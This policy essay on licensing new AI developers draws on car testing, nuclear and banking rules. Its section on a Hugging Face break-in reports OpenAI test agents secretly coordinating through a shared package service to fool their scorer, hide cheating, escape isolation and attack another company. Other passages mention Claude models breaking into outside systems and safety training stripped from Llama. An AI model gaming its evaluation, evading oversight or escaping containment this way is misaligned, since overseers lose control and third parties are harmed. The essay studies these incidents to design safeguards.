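Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its self-driving cars were at least as safe, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports this figure from *Driving to Safety*, a study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. If deaths happen at an average rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is *e* to the power of −*rn*, which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. At the human rate, *n* is then about 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

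By the same formula, 50,000 miles without a death rules out only death rates above one per 16,700 miles, which is about 5,500 times the human rate. The test is much better at finding common faults. If a car makes a certain mistake once every 10,000 miles on average, there is a 99% chance that the car will make that mistake at least once in 50,000 miles.

Cruise's cars had driven several million miles without a driver before the October crash. The failure required an unusual sequence of events, which engineers could have staged on a closed track or in a simulator if they had thought of it. Deliberately trying to cause rare failures is at least as important for AI as for cars, because some users will be looking for those failures.

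California also learned that a bad measure can be worse than none. Companies used to report every time a test driver took over from the car, including when the driver was only being cautious. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the department dropped these reports because they did not provide meaningful safety insights. Companies now report takeovers that follow a failure of the driving system. Under the old count, a company could have looked safer if its drivers intervened less. A count of the requests an AI model refuses could mislead in a similar way, since a developer could raise it by making the model refuse harmless requests.

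### How AI companies limited their strongest models

In 2026, Anthropic tried a staged release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose abilities it considered too dangerous for the public. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. On 7 April, Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own and open-source software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It offered them up to $100 million of free use and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it learned.

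The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the main delay was now in checking, disclosing and repairing them. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements. The delay in repairs suggests that the right length for a restricted release depends partly on conditions outside the model. Even a model that behaves perfectly for three months can be too dangerous to release if the people who maintain vulnerable software need six months to repair it.

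The restricted period could not last indefinitely either, because Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months. On 2 June it said that, as far as it knew, no developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that Anthropic announced a wider release of Fable 5, a version of the Mythos class of models, a week later. The safeguards may have been nearly ready on 2 June, but Anthropic was deciding both how strong they had to be and whether they were strong enough. If release criteria had been agreed in advance, outsiders could have judged the decision against them.

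On 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic turned both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood the government was worried about a way round Fable's safeguards. It objected that the technique was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It also said that testers, including the American and British governments, had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a method that defeated them broadly.

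The order showed that a company can withdraw a hosted model quickly, even one deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It also showed that a limit on one type of customer can become a complete shutdown if the company cannot separate those customers from the rest. A licence that limits types of customer should require a working identity system before the service opens.

Anthropic later restored and extended access. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced an expansion of its programme for verified security workers, and in October the company divided the programme into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms:

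| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware and confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and writing tools for them | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and payments between banks | Organisations, reviewed with the American government | Up to 25 |

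Approved organisations may work only on their own systems unless they get separate approval to serve clients. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let those clients prompt the model themselves. These rules prevent organisations from reselling access, which a simple cap on accounts would not. An organisation that applies for a higher tier can work in a lower one while it waits. Anthropic normally keeps users' data to look for misuse. One weakness is that applicants vouch for many of their own security controls.

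These are private rules, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI also has a trusted-access programme, and Axios argues that the two companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. A small security firm could lose business because a larger rival got access first. A licence could require the developer to publish its criteria for choosing customers and to let refused applicants appeal to someone outside the company.

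### A public system of tiers

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that public bodies decide who can use which models. Tier 1, for learning, would contain weaker models that anyone could download. Tier 2, for research and development, would add identity checks and monitoring as models became more capable. Tier 3 would contain the strongest models, available only to vetted organisations for approved purposes, with complete records of use.

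An independent evaluation body would assess a model's capability, autonomy, purpose and safety evidence, along with the dangers of the field where it will work. The highest tier indicated by any of these factors would apply. For autonomy, Toh and Jain use a scale from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, create other agents or change how it runs. Levels 3 and 4 push a model toward Tier 3 even if its abilities are modest. Assessing autonomy separately from capability is useful for licensing because a developer can turn a chatbot into an agent without retraining it.

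A company with no record would probably start with tighter restrictions. A model not yet shown to meet its tier's safety requirements would get the narrowest access in that tier, or be placed provisionally in the next tier up. Toh and Jain propose a formula that limits how widely people may use a model. The limit falls as risk increases and rises with evidence of safety. They do not give numbers, so two regulators could apply the formula to the same model and reach different limits.

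Toh and Jain's top tier is also too broad. Hundreds of millions of people already use models at or near the frontier for ordinary work, and the tier, read literally, would take those models away from everyone outside a vetted organisation. Anthropic's division by function is more precise, since most customers can keep the model while only approved teams get the dangerous abilities. That approach depends on safeguards that are hard to get round, so Toh and Jain's would be safer for a newcomer with untested safeguards.

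### The break-in at Hugging Face

Most of these rules concern customers, but the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a research prototype that had no customers and that OpenAI did not intend to release. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructed the attack from more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

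On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden data to prove it had succeeded. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. But some tasks had mistakenly been made impossible, and agents stuck on them found they could leave each other messages on an internal service that supplied software packages. About 1,200 agents eventually joined in.

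Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking in, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got them. One agent began assigning work to hundreds of others, and the group looked for ways to fool the scorer and hide evidence of cheating. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. About 700 agents took part in the attack, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Many recognised that it was outside their task and joined anyway.

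METR's account has limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI tools to read the records, and these tools were often unreliable. OpenAI supplied the data and about $400,000 worth of free computing. The inquiry did not cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes. METR's figures for the numbers of agents are therefore estimates, though its account of the main events agrees with OpenAI's.

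According to OpenAI's account, a monitoring tool had raised an alarm on 27 June during an earlier run of the same test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July, made some repairs and restarted the tests two days later. The main attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July.

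A licence that limited only OpenAI's customers would not have prevented any of this. Limits on dangerous functions would not have helped either, because OpenAI had turned off its customer safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI says those safeguards would have flagged the behaviour, but a regulator could not simply require them in every test, because an evaluator has to see a model's full abilities to know what to protect against.

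The agents had no direct internet access, but they got out through the shared package service and broke into another company. A rule that banned only direct access could have been satisfied while this happened. The rule should cover everything a model can reach, including through other systems, and an outside team should try to escape from the test environment before the model enters it. The agents also acted with much more freedom than OpenAI intended. By gathering passwords and directing other agents, they behaved like systems at the top of Toh and Jain's autonomy scale.

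A cap on the number of agents would have made coordination harder. METR found that the group achieved things no agent could have managed alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. But good containment would still have been necessary with fewer agents, because in May a single agent, blocked from files it needed, had already tried to break out through the same service.

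Limits on internet access, autonomy and the number of copies should start with the first internal test, when the regulator reviews the test environment. Limits on users and customers can start at release. California licenses self-driving cars for testing on public roads as well as for commercial service, but a company can test them on a private track without a DMV permit. An AI developer's test environment is comparable to a private track only if the models cannot get out of it.

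### Weights that nobody can recall

Publishing a model's weights removes every other limit in the table, because anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines for any purpose. Toh and Jain cite a team that removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with less than $200 of computing. Safety tests that the original model passed are weak evidence that such altered versions are safe. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5, the June order could have stopped new downloads from the company but not the use of existing copies.

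Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being safe, with the same invented benefit of 1 and harm of 9 as before. If the developer hosts the model and can withdraw it after a tenth of the harm has occurred, release has an expected value of 0.62. If the developer publishes the weights, the expected value is −1. Even if publishing doubled the benefit, the expected value would still be −0.2. The regulator could therefore sensibly approve a hosted service and refuse publication on the same evidence.

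Open weights have large benefits. Hospitals can run a model without sending patient data elsewhere, researchers can examine it, and people can adapt it for languages that big companies neglect. Open weights also help start-ups, which can win users without paying for the servers to run their models.

A national rule cannot keep such models out of the country either. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that Chinese developers are releasing more and more open-weight models, which are easy to adopt and hard to control afterwards. If a British or American newcomer were stopped from publishing a model weaker than those, it would lose customers and almost nobody would be safer. The ban should apply to models that are more dangerous than the best ones already available to download, judged after experts have removed their safeguards and trained them further. The regulator would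 have to review this threshold often, because it would rise as others published stronger models.

### Small-scale service and the newcomer

The type of limit greatly affects how much a newcomer can earn. A newcomer capped at 10,000 users paying $20 a month would take in $2.4 million a year, very little compared with the $170 million training run in the earlier example. Fifty vetted businesses paying $1 million each would bring in $50 million, and the regulator would know who they were. A limit on the type of customer may therefore protect the public better than a user cap and cost the newcomer less. However, careful businesses are unlikely to misuse the model, so the regulator would learn little from them about how the public would use it.

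Checking those businesses is expensive for a small company. The regulator could keep a shared register of verified organisations that any licensed developer could use, as long as it protected the register from theft. Newcomers would then not have to build a programme like Anthropic's.

A small public service produces evidence much faster than a fleet of cars. If 10,000 users have ten conversations a day each, the developer sees 3 million a month. By the formula used for miles, if a particular harm doesn't occur for a month, the developer can be 95% confident that it happens less than about once in a million conversations. But if 100 million people used the service as often, a harm at that rate could still happen 1,000 times a day.

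One good reason to raise a user cap in steps is that each increase can reveal rarer harms. Going from 10,000 users to 100 million takes four tenfold increases, and a month of service at each new level can reveal harms ten times rarer than a month at the previous one. This works only if the developer can notice the harms and stays within each limit long enough for slow effects to appear. Even then, a clean record is weaker evidence of safety if nobody tried to use the system to cause harm.

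Some harms also depend on scale. Ten agents sharing a service might never have organised themselves as the 1,200 did at OpenAI. A developer should therefore test larger groups of agents in isolation before it raises the number that customers can run. These tests would take some computing time, but they would burden a newcomer much less than waiting years for a rare failure to appear by chance.

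## Which safety staff should a new developer be required to have?

The limits on a new developer work only if somebody at the company notices a problem and can act on it. After the June alarm at OpenAI, the staff on call saw no need to stop the test. A larger team might not have helped if nobody had the job of questioning that judgement.

A staffing condition can require enough competent people to do the safety work, people inside the company who can challenge its decisions, or outside assessors. None of these can replace the others, because a big safety team may have no say over a release date, an internal critic may have nobody to run tests, and an outside assessor depends on the access the company gives.

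### What nuclear and bank regulators require

Under the licensing guide of Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), an operator must show that it has the structure, people and skills to manage safety in everything the site does, but British nuclear regulation sets no standard number of staff. The operator records its structure, people and skills in a "nuclear baseline" and checks any later reorganisation against it. An applicant can be short of people when it applies, provided it knows enough to deal with ONR and has a credible plan to fill the gaps before it gets the licence.

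Internal challenge has to start earlier. By the time it applies for a licence, the company must have completed its arrangements for a nuclear safety committee and explained who will provide independent challenge, including any "internal regulator" (a team within the company that oversees its work). Directors have a personal reason to listen, because prosecutors can charge a director whose neglect led to a safety offence, and a convicted director can be disqualified.

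A British bank, by contrast, can enter mobilisation with only three senior leaders and add its other key managers and independent directors before leaving that stage. The Bank of England encourages new banks to recruit the remaining managers early so that they can influence how the bank is built. It does not expect significant staff changes during mobilisation, and may change the conditions for leaving if they happen.

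In *Considering Bank Age and Performance for De Novo Status*, Jones, Myers and Wilkinson write that American regulators expect a new bank to have experienced senior managers and at least two outside directors with banking experience. They explain that the investors behind a new bank may know little about banking, which weakens their oversight of its managers. Even experienced managers may have worked only at established banks, and running a new one is different. An AI researcher from a large company may likewise have relied on security and testing systems that somebody else built.

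The order used in nuclear licensing suits AI better than the one used in British banking. A developer's early choices, such as its network design, can be hard to reverse, so someone has to be able to challenge them from the start.

### A staffing condition for an AI developer

| Post | What the holder must show | Reports to | What stops if nobody covers the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of safety | Can write and defend a safety case for the planned model | Chief executive, with direct access to the board | New large training runs, new internal uses and releases |
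| Head of security | Has protected valuable systems against skilled attackers | Chief executive, with direct access to the board | New large training runs and new copies of the weights |
| Head of testing | Can find faults that the regulator has planted in an evaluation | Head of safety | Any step that depends on new test results |
| Duty officers, day and night | Can halt a run within the agreed time in a surprise drill | Head of safety | Frontier training and tests of agents |
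| Independent safety officer | Knows enough to dispute the other heads' conclusions | Outside directors | Applications to pass a hold point |
| Two outside directors | At least one has managed safety or security in AI or another hazardous industry | Shareholders | Applications to pass a hold point |

The independent safety officer would do none of the safety work, so they would have no work of their own to defend. The officer would write an opinion on every safety case, and the company would have to send that opinion to the regulator unedited. Outside directors should set the officer's pay, because a chief executive who wants to release a model has a reason to reward an officer who agrees.

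The directors, the independent officer and the heads of safety and security should be in post when the provisional licence begins. The head of testing and the duty officers can be appointed later, as long as they are in post before the first large training run. Before opening a public service, a developer would also need someone in charge of detecting misuse.

Requiring safety staff to have years of experience at a frontier lab would be a mistake. Newcomers could then hire only people who had worked for their competitors, and the rule would exclude people with useful skills from aviation, nuclear safety and computer security. Practical tests are fairer than a list of former employers and harder to fake.

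Everyone in the table except the directors should be able to read the relevant logs and test the model without asking the team that built it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI, alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their test environment. If that is right, access alone would not have been enough, so the licence should also require a named person to review a sample of agents' actions every day and record what they find.

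### The power to stop a run

Any duty officer, head of department or independent safety officer should be able to stop a run on their own authority. Both the head of safety and the independent safety officer should have to agree before it restarts. The board could overrule them in writing, but would have to tell the regulator before the run restarted.

A mistaken stop costs far less than a serious accident. At the earlier price of $2.50 per chip-hour, leaving 30,000 chips idle for four hours costs $300,000. If stopping in time would prevent $100 million of damage, a stop is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real emergency is above 0.3%. An officer who waits to be fairly sure would act far too late. The company should therefore not be allowed to punish an officer for a reasonable false alarm.

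The developer would still need accurate alarms. Ten false alarms a week, each causing a four-hour stop, would take up 40 of the week's 168 hours, and managers would soon press the safety officers to ignore the alarms.

### When a post falls vacant

The company should tell the regulator within two working days when someone in a required post resigns, and on the same day if no deputy is available. A rule that stopped all work at every vacancy would be unworkable. Suppose a company has five key posts, each holder stays for two years on average, and a replacement takes four months to find. Each post is then empty a seventh of the time, and all five are filled only about 46% of the time, so the rule would stop work more than half the time.

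If every post had a trained deputy who was as likely to leave as the post's holder, at least one post would have neither a holder nor a deputy about 10% of the time. Deputies are therefore worth requiring, though they should not fill in for more than about 90 days. They also make it harder for a rival to halt a new developer's model training by hiring its head of security.

The stoppages in the table are limited for the same reason. Losing the head of testing should not shut down a service the regulator has already approved, but losing the last duty officer should stop training immediately, because nobody would be there to respond to an alarm.

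### Would protection from dismissal have helped at OpenAI?

An officer whom the chief executive can dismiss at will may hesitate to stop a profitable project. The licence could forbid a company to dismiss, demote or cut the pay of a protected person until it had given written reasons, heard the person's reply and won the support of most of its outside directors. The regulator would receive the reasons and could interview the person privately. If the company suspected a leak, it could suspend the person's access at once and tell the regulator the same day.

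OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, which became public on 1 October 2026, is a good test of this clause. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside group investigating the Hugging Face attack, and Mikita Balesni also worked on OpenAI's investigation. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but it gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR.

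The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak said publicly that OpenAI gave him a reason only verbally, and that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that Korbak followed the policies as they stood, while the company was still writing its rules for the investigation. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor. According to the letter, he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

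Wang's case concerns an executive's email account, which she had permission to use for recruiting. The letter says that she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it did not. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. The letter also mentions a rumour that the researchers had shared a board-level memo. They say OpenAI never put this allegation to them.

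The public evidence does not show who is right. A clause that covered only the posts in the table would probably have protected none of the three. It might instead have protected OpenAI's head of safety, who Korbak says told him the company no longer trusted him. The clause should therefore also cover anyone the company appoints to work with the regulator or an outside assessor, and any employee who raises a safety concern with them in good faith.

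With that wider clause, Korbak would have received a written reason, and all three could have answered the rumour about the memo. IT records could have shown when Wang asked for her access to be removed and how quickly she reported the message. If OpenAI's account is correct, the company could still have cut off their access on the first day and dismissed them a few weeks later. That delay is a small burden for a company, but it matters if a dismissal might be hiding a safety problem.

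The main disagreement is over whether the rules were clear. A licence should require the company to write down, before an outside assessor starts work, what its staff may share, who they may share it with, and who can approve exceptions. Korbak and colleagues ask for something similar.

An earlier case shows why contact with the board also needs protection. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, gave the board a memo about weak security after a major security incident. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, reports Aschenbrenner's claim that the personnel department officially warned him for doing so. The main official reason for his dismissal was a leak of information to outside researchers, but he says the company told him that the memo was why it dismissed him instead of only warning him.

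A developer should also tell the regulator when it removes an outside director, because it could otherwise replace the directors first and the safety officer afterwards. According to Fortune (2024), three OpenAI directors who focused on the safety of advanced AI lost their seats in November 2023, when the company dismissed and quickly rehired its chief executive, Sam Altman.

No licence clause can stop a manager from leaving an unwelcome independent safety officer out of meetings, so the regulator should meet the officer alone every few months and ask what information has become harder to get.

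### Does a headcount rule measure anything?

A rule that safety staff must make up 10% of the workforce would be easy to check but also easy to satisfy on paper. A developer with 60 employees could give six of its engineers new job titles, or count lawyers and customer-service moderators, who cannot tell whether a model has escaped its test environment. Developers are also giving more of their work to AI systems, so the number of employees is a less reliable guide to how much activity the safety team must watch.

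Headcount matters when a particular job requires a certain number of people. A week has 168 hours, so covering one duty post at all times takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays and illness. A company with two duty officers cannot provide that cover. A sudden fall in the number of safety staff is also a useful warning, even if the original number was arbitrary.

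The better test is whether the team can do its work. ONR may ask an applicant to do "shadow working", a trial period in which the company operates as though it already had its licence. New companies usually need the most shadow working. An AI regulator could run a similar trial for a month before the first large training run. The regulator could trigger an alarm at three in the morning, hide a fault in a test report, and have a senior manager ask for permission to skip a check. These exercises would test whether staff were competent and whether they could refuse an order.

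### The cost of a minimum team

The table implies about nine full-time employees: four senior staff and five duty officers. Few reliable public figures exist for how many people could fill these posts or what they earn, so any cost estimate has to assume a salary.

| Assumed yearly cost per person | Cost of nine people over 18 months | Share of a $170 million training run | Share of a $17 million training run |
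|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $4.1 million | 2% | 24% |
| $700,000 | $9.5 million | 6% | 56% |
| $2 million | $27 million | 16% | 159% |

A developer that can afford a run of 10²⁶ operations can afford the team, even at very high salaries. The team is a much heavier burden for a developer that starts with a run a tenth of that size, as the regulator might prefer. Some of the duty officers could be engineers who do other work during quiet shifts, which would reduce the extra cost.

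The shortage of qualified people may matter more than their pay. If a newcomer hires its head of safety from a company with a stronger model, the public could end up less safe. Regulators could require newcomers to train deputies and could fund training places, but neither would help much in the first year. If qualified people are very scarce, requiring every newcomer to employ nine of them will limit entry without making any applicant more careful.

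### Shared and contracted specialists

Nuclear operators use many contractors, but ONR expects each operator to remain an "intelligent customer", with staff of its own who can see when work is necessary, specify it, supervise it and judge the result. The same applies to advice from a parent company. A subsidiary may use the group's central technical team, but it remains responsible for safety on its site and has to make its own decisions there. ONR is flexible with small, lower-risk sites such as research reactors, which may need more outside support.

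A small AI developer could hire contractors to try to break into its network, experts to try to misuse its model, and an outside firm to do much of its routine testing. It could also share night and weekend monitoring with other developers. Four developers sharing one monitoring centre for the 128 hours a week outside normal working hours would need about four officers in total, instead of about four each. The officers would need the power to stop a run at any of the developers, and enough colleagues on call to handle emergencies at two of them at once.

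The developer should not share its heads of safety and security or its independent safety officer with other developers. Someone who works for three competitors may not know any of them well enough to object in time, and could carry secrets between them. The head of testing can rely on contractors only if the developer's own staff can judge their work. The regulator could test this by adding several serious errors to a contractor's report and seeing how many the staff find. If they miss most of them, the developer can't judge the contractor's reports well enough to use them.

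Developers that share specialists also share those specialists' blind spots. If one firm tests ten newcomers with the same method, a flaw that lets an unsafe model pass at one company may let unsafe models pass at all ten. A contractor that helped design a developer's safeguards should never be its official assessor, because it would be assessing its own work.

### Outside assessors in the FRONTIER Act

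The bill before the US House of Representatives would require two kinds of outside assessor. A large developer would have to hire an auditor once a year to check whether it has followed its own safety framework. A very large developer would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess whether its framework and other precautions are good enough. A new developer with too little revenue to reach these tiers would not have to hire either.

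| | Yearly auditor | Licensed verification organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it | The developer | The developer, from those with a federal licence |
| Qualification | Demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety | An approved plan covering its methods and the qualifications of its staff |
| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and pay may not depend on the result | Must demonstrate independence from the AI industry; detailed rules on conflicts and funding to follow |
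| Where the report goes first | The developer | The developer and the government at the same time |
| Risk to a careless assessor | No licence to lose under the bill | Loss of its licence |

The auditor must examine how the developer appoints and empowers the senior staff responsible for its framework. This is useful, but the bill doesn't list any posts that the developer must fill, and it doesn't protect the people who hold them from dismissal.

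A verification organisation may subcontract parts of its work but remains responsible for all of it. Subcontractors must meet the same rules on conflicts of interest and qualifications. The lead assessor must certify that the organisation was qualified to do the assessment. The regulator should test that claim, because an organisation that depends on subcontractors also needs to be an intelligent customer, able to understand and judge the work it contracts out.

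In both cases, the developer chooses the assessor and pays it. Banning payment by results removes the most direct financial incentive to approve a model, but an assessor still knows that an angry client may go elsewhere next year. The bill counters this pressure by revoking a verification organisation's licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate protections. The organisation can keep its licence if it had identified the failure and recommended adequate repairs that the developer did not make.

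This gives an assessor a good reason to report faults. It may also lead assessors to list every conceivable weakness, particularly when they do not know a newcomer's systems, which could keep out capable companies. Lawsuits add little pressure because the bill makes licensed organisations immune from claims over catastrophic harm, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct.

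For a provisional licence, the regulator should choose the assessor and charge the developer for the work. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation already recovers the cost of its own licensing work from applicants, so a company can pay for scrutiny without choosing who provides it. The regulator could also test assessors by giving some a safety case with known faults and others a sound one, to identify those who are too lenient or too cautious.

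Verification organisations are also in short supply. The bill does not require verification until at least a year after the government has licensed the first organisation able to take on a client. It also requires a yearly report on the number of organisations, their independence and whether they can meet demand. Strict independence rules will make the shortage worse, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. A waiting period after leaving a developer, and a ban on owning its shares, would exclude fewer of these people than a lifetime bar.

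An assessor who works inside the company sees more than one who visits twice a year. Altman promised in September to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The dismissed researchers fear that OpenAI will retreat from this promise, but the company says it has not abandoned it, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A new developer has fewer secrets and fewer teams, so one or two resident assessors could follow most of its work. But they might become friends with the people they assess, so the regulator should replace them about once a year.

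## How closely should a new developer be inspected, and for how long?

An assessor working inside a company can monitor it from day to day, but the regulator still has to decide how often to examine the company formally and when to reduce that scrutiny. American bank regulators follow a fixed timetable, whose length they have changed three times since 2009.

### The first years of an American bank

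According to Jones and colleagues, a new bank has a limited examination within six months of opening and a full one within 12 months. It then has a full examination every 12 months until it has had three and has been open for at least three years. Established, healthy community banks have one every 18 months, though regulators may examine a weak bank as often as every six months.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, extended this period from three years to seven in August 2009. Banks less than seven years old accounted for a disproportionate share of the failures in 2008 and 2009. Most of these young banks failed in their fourth to seventh years, when the extra supervision had already ended. In its letter announcing the change, the FDIC listed what troubled young banks had in common:

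- rapid growth;
- heavy reliance on unstable funding, such as deposits bought through brokers;
- lending concentrated in a few areas without the expertise to manage it;
- large departures from the business plan that the FDIC had approved;
- breaches of the conditions attached to their deposit insurance;
- weak risk management;
- little oversight of outside companies working for them;
- loans too recent to show how they would perform in a downturn.

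The failures do not prove that banks become dangerous four years after opening, because the effect of age cannot be separated from the effect of the property boom and crash. A bank in its fifth year in 2009 had done most of its growing during the boom, and the crash then hit banks of every age at once. The list of warning signs is more useful than the seven-year period, because a supervisor can watch for most of the signs in a bank of any age. The FDIC returned to a three-year period in 2016, when very few new banks were opening, and the Federal Reserve cut its own period from five years to three in 2020.

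### When does a bank stop looking new?

In a 2022 paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, Jones and colleagues tested whether three years was about the right time to treat a bank as new, using the yearly accounts of American commercial banks from 1995 to 2018. Their statistical model uses a bank's capital, loans, earnings and funding to estimate the probability that it is in its first three years, adjusting for its local economy and ownership. They fitted the model by comparing banks in their first three years with banks at least 14 years old, then applied it to a separate set of banks of all ages. A method that divides the results into two natural groups put the boundary at 42%, so banks with a higher probability look new and the rest look established.

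Almost every bank still looked new in its second year. In the third year, the median probability of looking new was 60%, but the middle half of banks ranged from 22% to 93%. By the fourth year, most had fallen below the boundary for looking new, and the study concluded that three years was reasonable.

The model made errors in both directions. It classed as established 403 (23%) of the 1,756 yearly records from banks in their first three years, and it classed as new 544 of the 73,297 records from older banks. Those 544 were less than 1% of the older banks' records, but 29% of all the records that the model classed as new. The study reports that nearly 99% of the model's classifications were correct, which is only slightly better than the 97.7% it would have achieved by classing every record as established.

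The authors suggest that regulators could release fast-maturing banks early, although most would be released less than a year sooner. They also accept that defining "new" as three years may have influenced the result. When they repeated the analysis with five-year and seven-year periods, 42% and 49% of new banks' records, respectively, looked like those of established banks, so the longer periods fitted the data less well.

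The study did not examine which banks failed, and a bank that looks mature may still be likely to fail. For example, bad loans equalled 0.6% of assets at new banks and 1.4% at established ones, so if two banks are otherwise identical, the model rates the one with more bad loans as more mature.

New loans look sound because borrowers rarely miss payments soon after they borrow. Fast growth hides poor lending for longer because it keeps most of a bank's loans new. Suppose a bank doubles its lending every year, nobody repays early, and 4% of loans go bad when they are two years old. Only a quarter of the bank's loans are that old, so bad loans are 1% of the total. If the bank stops growing, the figure reaches 4% within two years, although its lending standards never changed.

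The Kansas City study and the FDIC's reasons for the extension are therefore compatible. A bank in its fourth year can have the earnings and growth of an established bank and still hold loans that will fail in the next recession. Some of the model's mistakes might also help a supervisor. Jones and colleagues think the older banks that looked most like new ones were probably poor performers with low earnings and fast-growing loans. Such banks would be good candidates for an extra examination.

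An AI developer's first release, like a new loan, normally shows few problems in its first quarter, whether the model is good or bad. Users may need months to find a way round its safeguards, and customers may not yet have connected it to anything important.

### Britain's growing banks

The PRA regards a British bank as "growing" from about one to five years after it gets a full licence. Such banks tend to grow fast, lose money, depend on regular injections of capital, change their strategy often and have immature controls. The PRA has also found that many concentrate on getting the licence and underestimate the work that comes afterwards.

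It therefore raises its standards as a bank ages. By its third year a bank normally has three independent directors instead of two, and by its fifth independent directors make up a majority of the board. A new bank's risk controls can be untested, but by the third year the bank should be refining them from experience, and by the fifth they should be mature. A bank with an experienced parent may have to meet the full standard sooner.

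According to the Bank of England's *Life as an authorised bank (without restrictions)*, a new bank has a monthly call with the PRA, for which it may have to supply board papers and audit reports. The PRA visits once a year, holds a formal review about 12 months after launch, and can add reviews if it becomes concerned. The FCA usually meets the bank twice a year and, between meetings, expects it to report important events, such as a change of strategy, a computer failure that affects customers, a data breach or a change in senior management.

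Monthly calls are an easy way to follow a company's plans, but they depend on honest answers. At the Bank of London, the PRA began to uncover the false capital figures by comparing two of the group's returns. An AI regulator should likewise spend part of each month comparing records, such as the developer's list of training runs and the data centre's bills.

### What a clean record proves

Three years without an accident is weak evidence that a developer is safe. The formula used earlier for miles also works for months. With no accident in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the accident rate is about 3/*n*. After 36 clean months, the bound is about 8% a month. A company with that accident rate would have a 63% chance of at least one accident in the following year.

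A developer with 18 clean months, the length of the provisional licence proposed earlier, has ruled out only rates above about 15% a month. It would need roughly 25 years to rule out rates above 1%. Even these figures are optimistic because they treat all months as alike, when most of the record may come from models much weaker than the one the developer now wants to train.

The record is also only as reliable as the company's ability to notice failures. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of the models' work, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering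 material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January, a month previously thought to be free of incidents.

Safeguards can also fail without causing a visible accident. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automatic filter). As a result, the company revised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks upward. An inspector who counted only accidents could have concluded that the safeguard was fully working during those eleven months.

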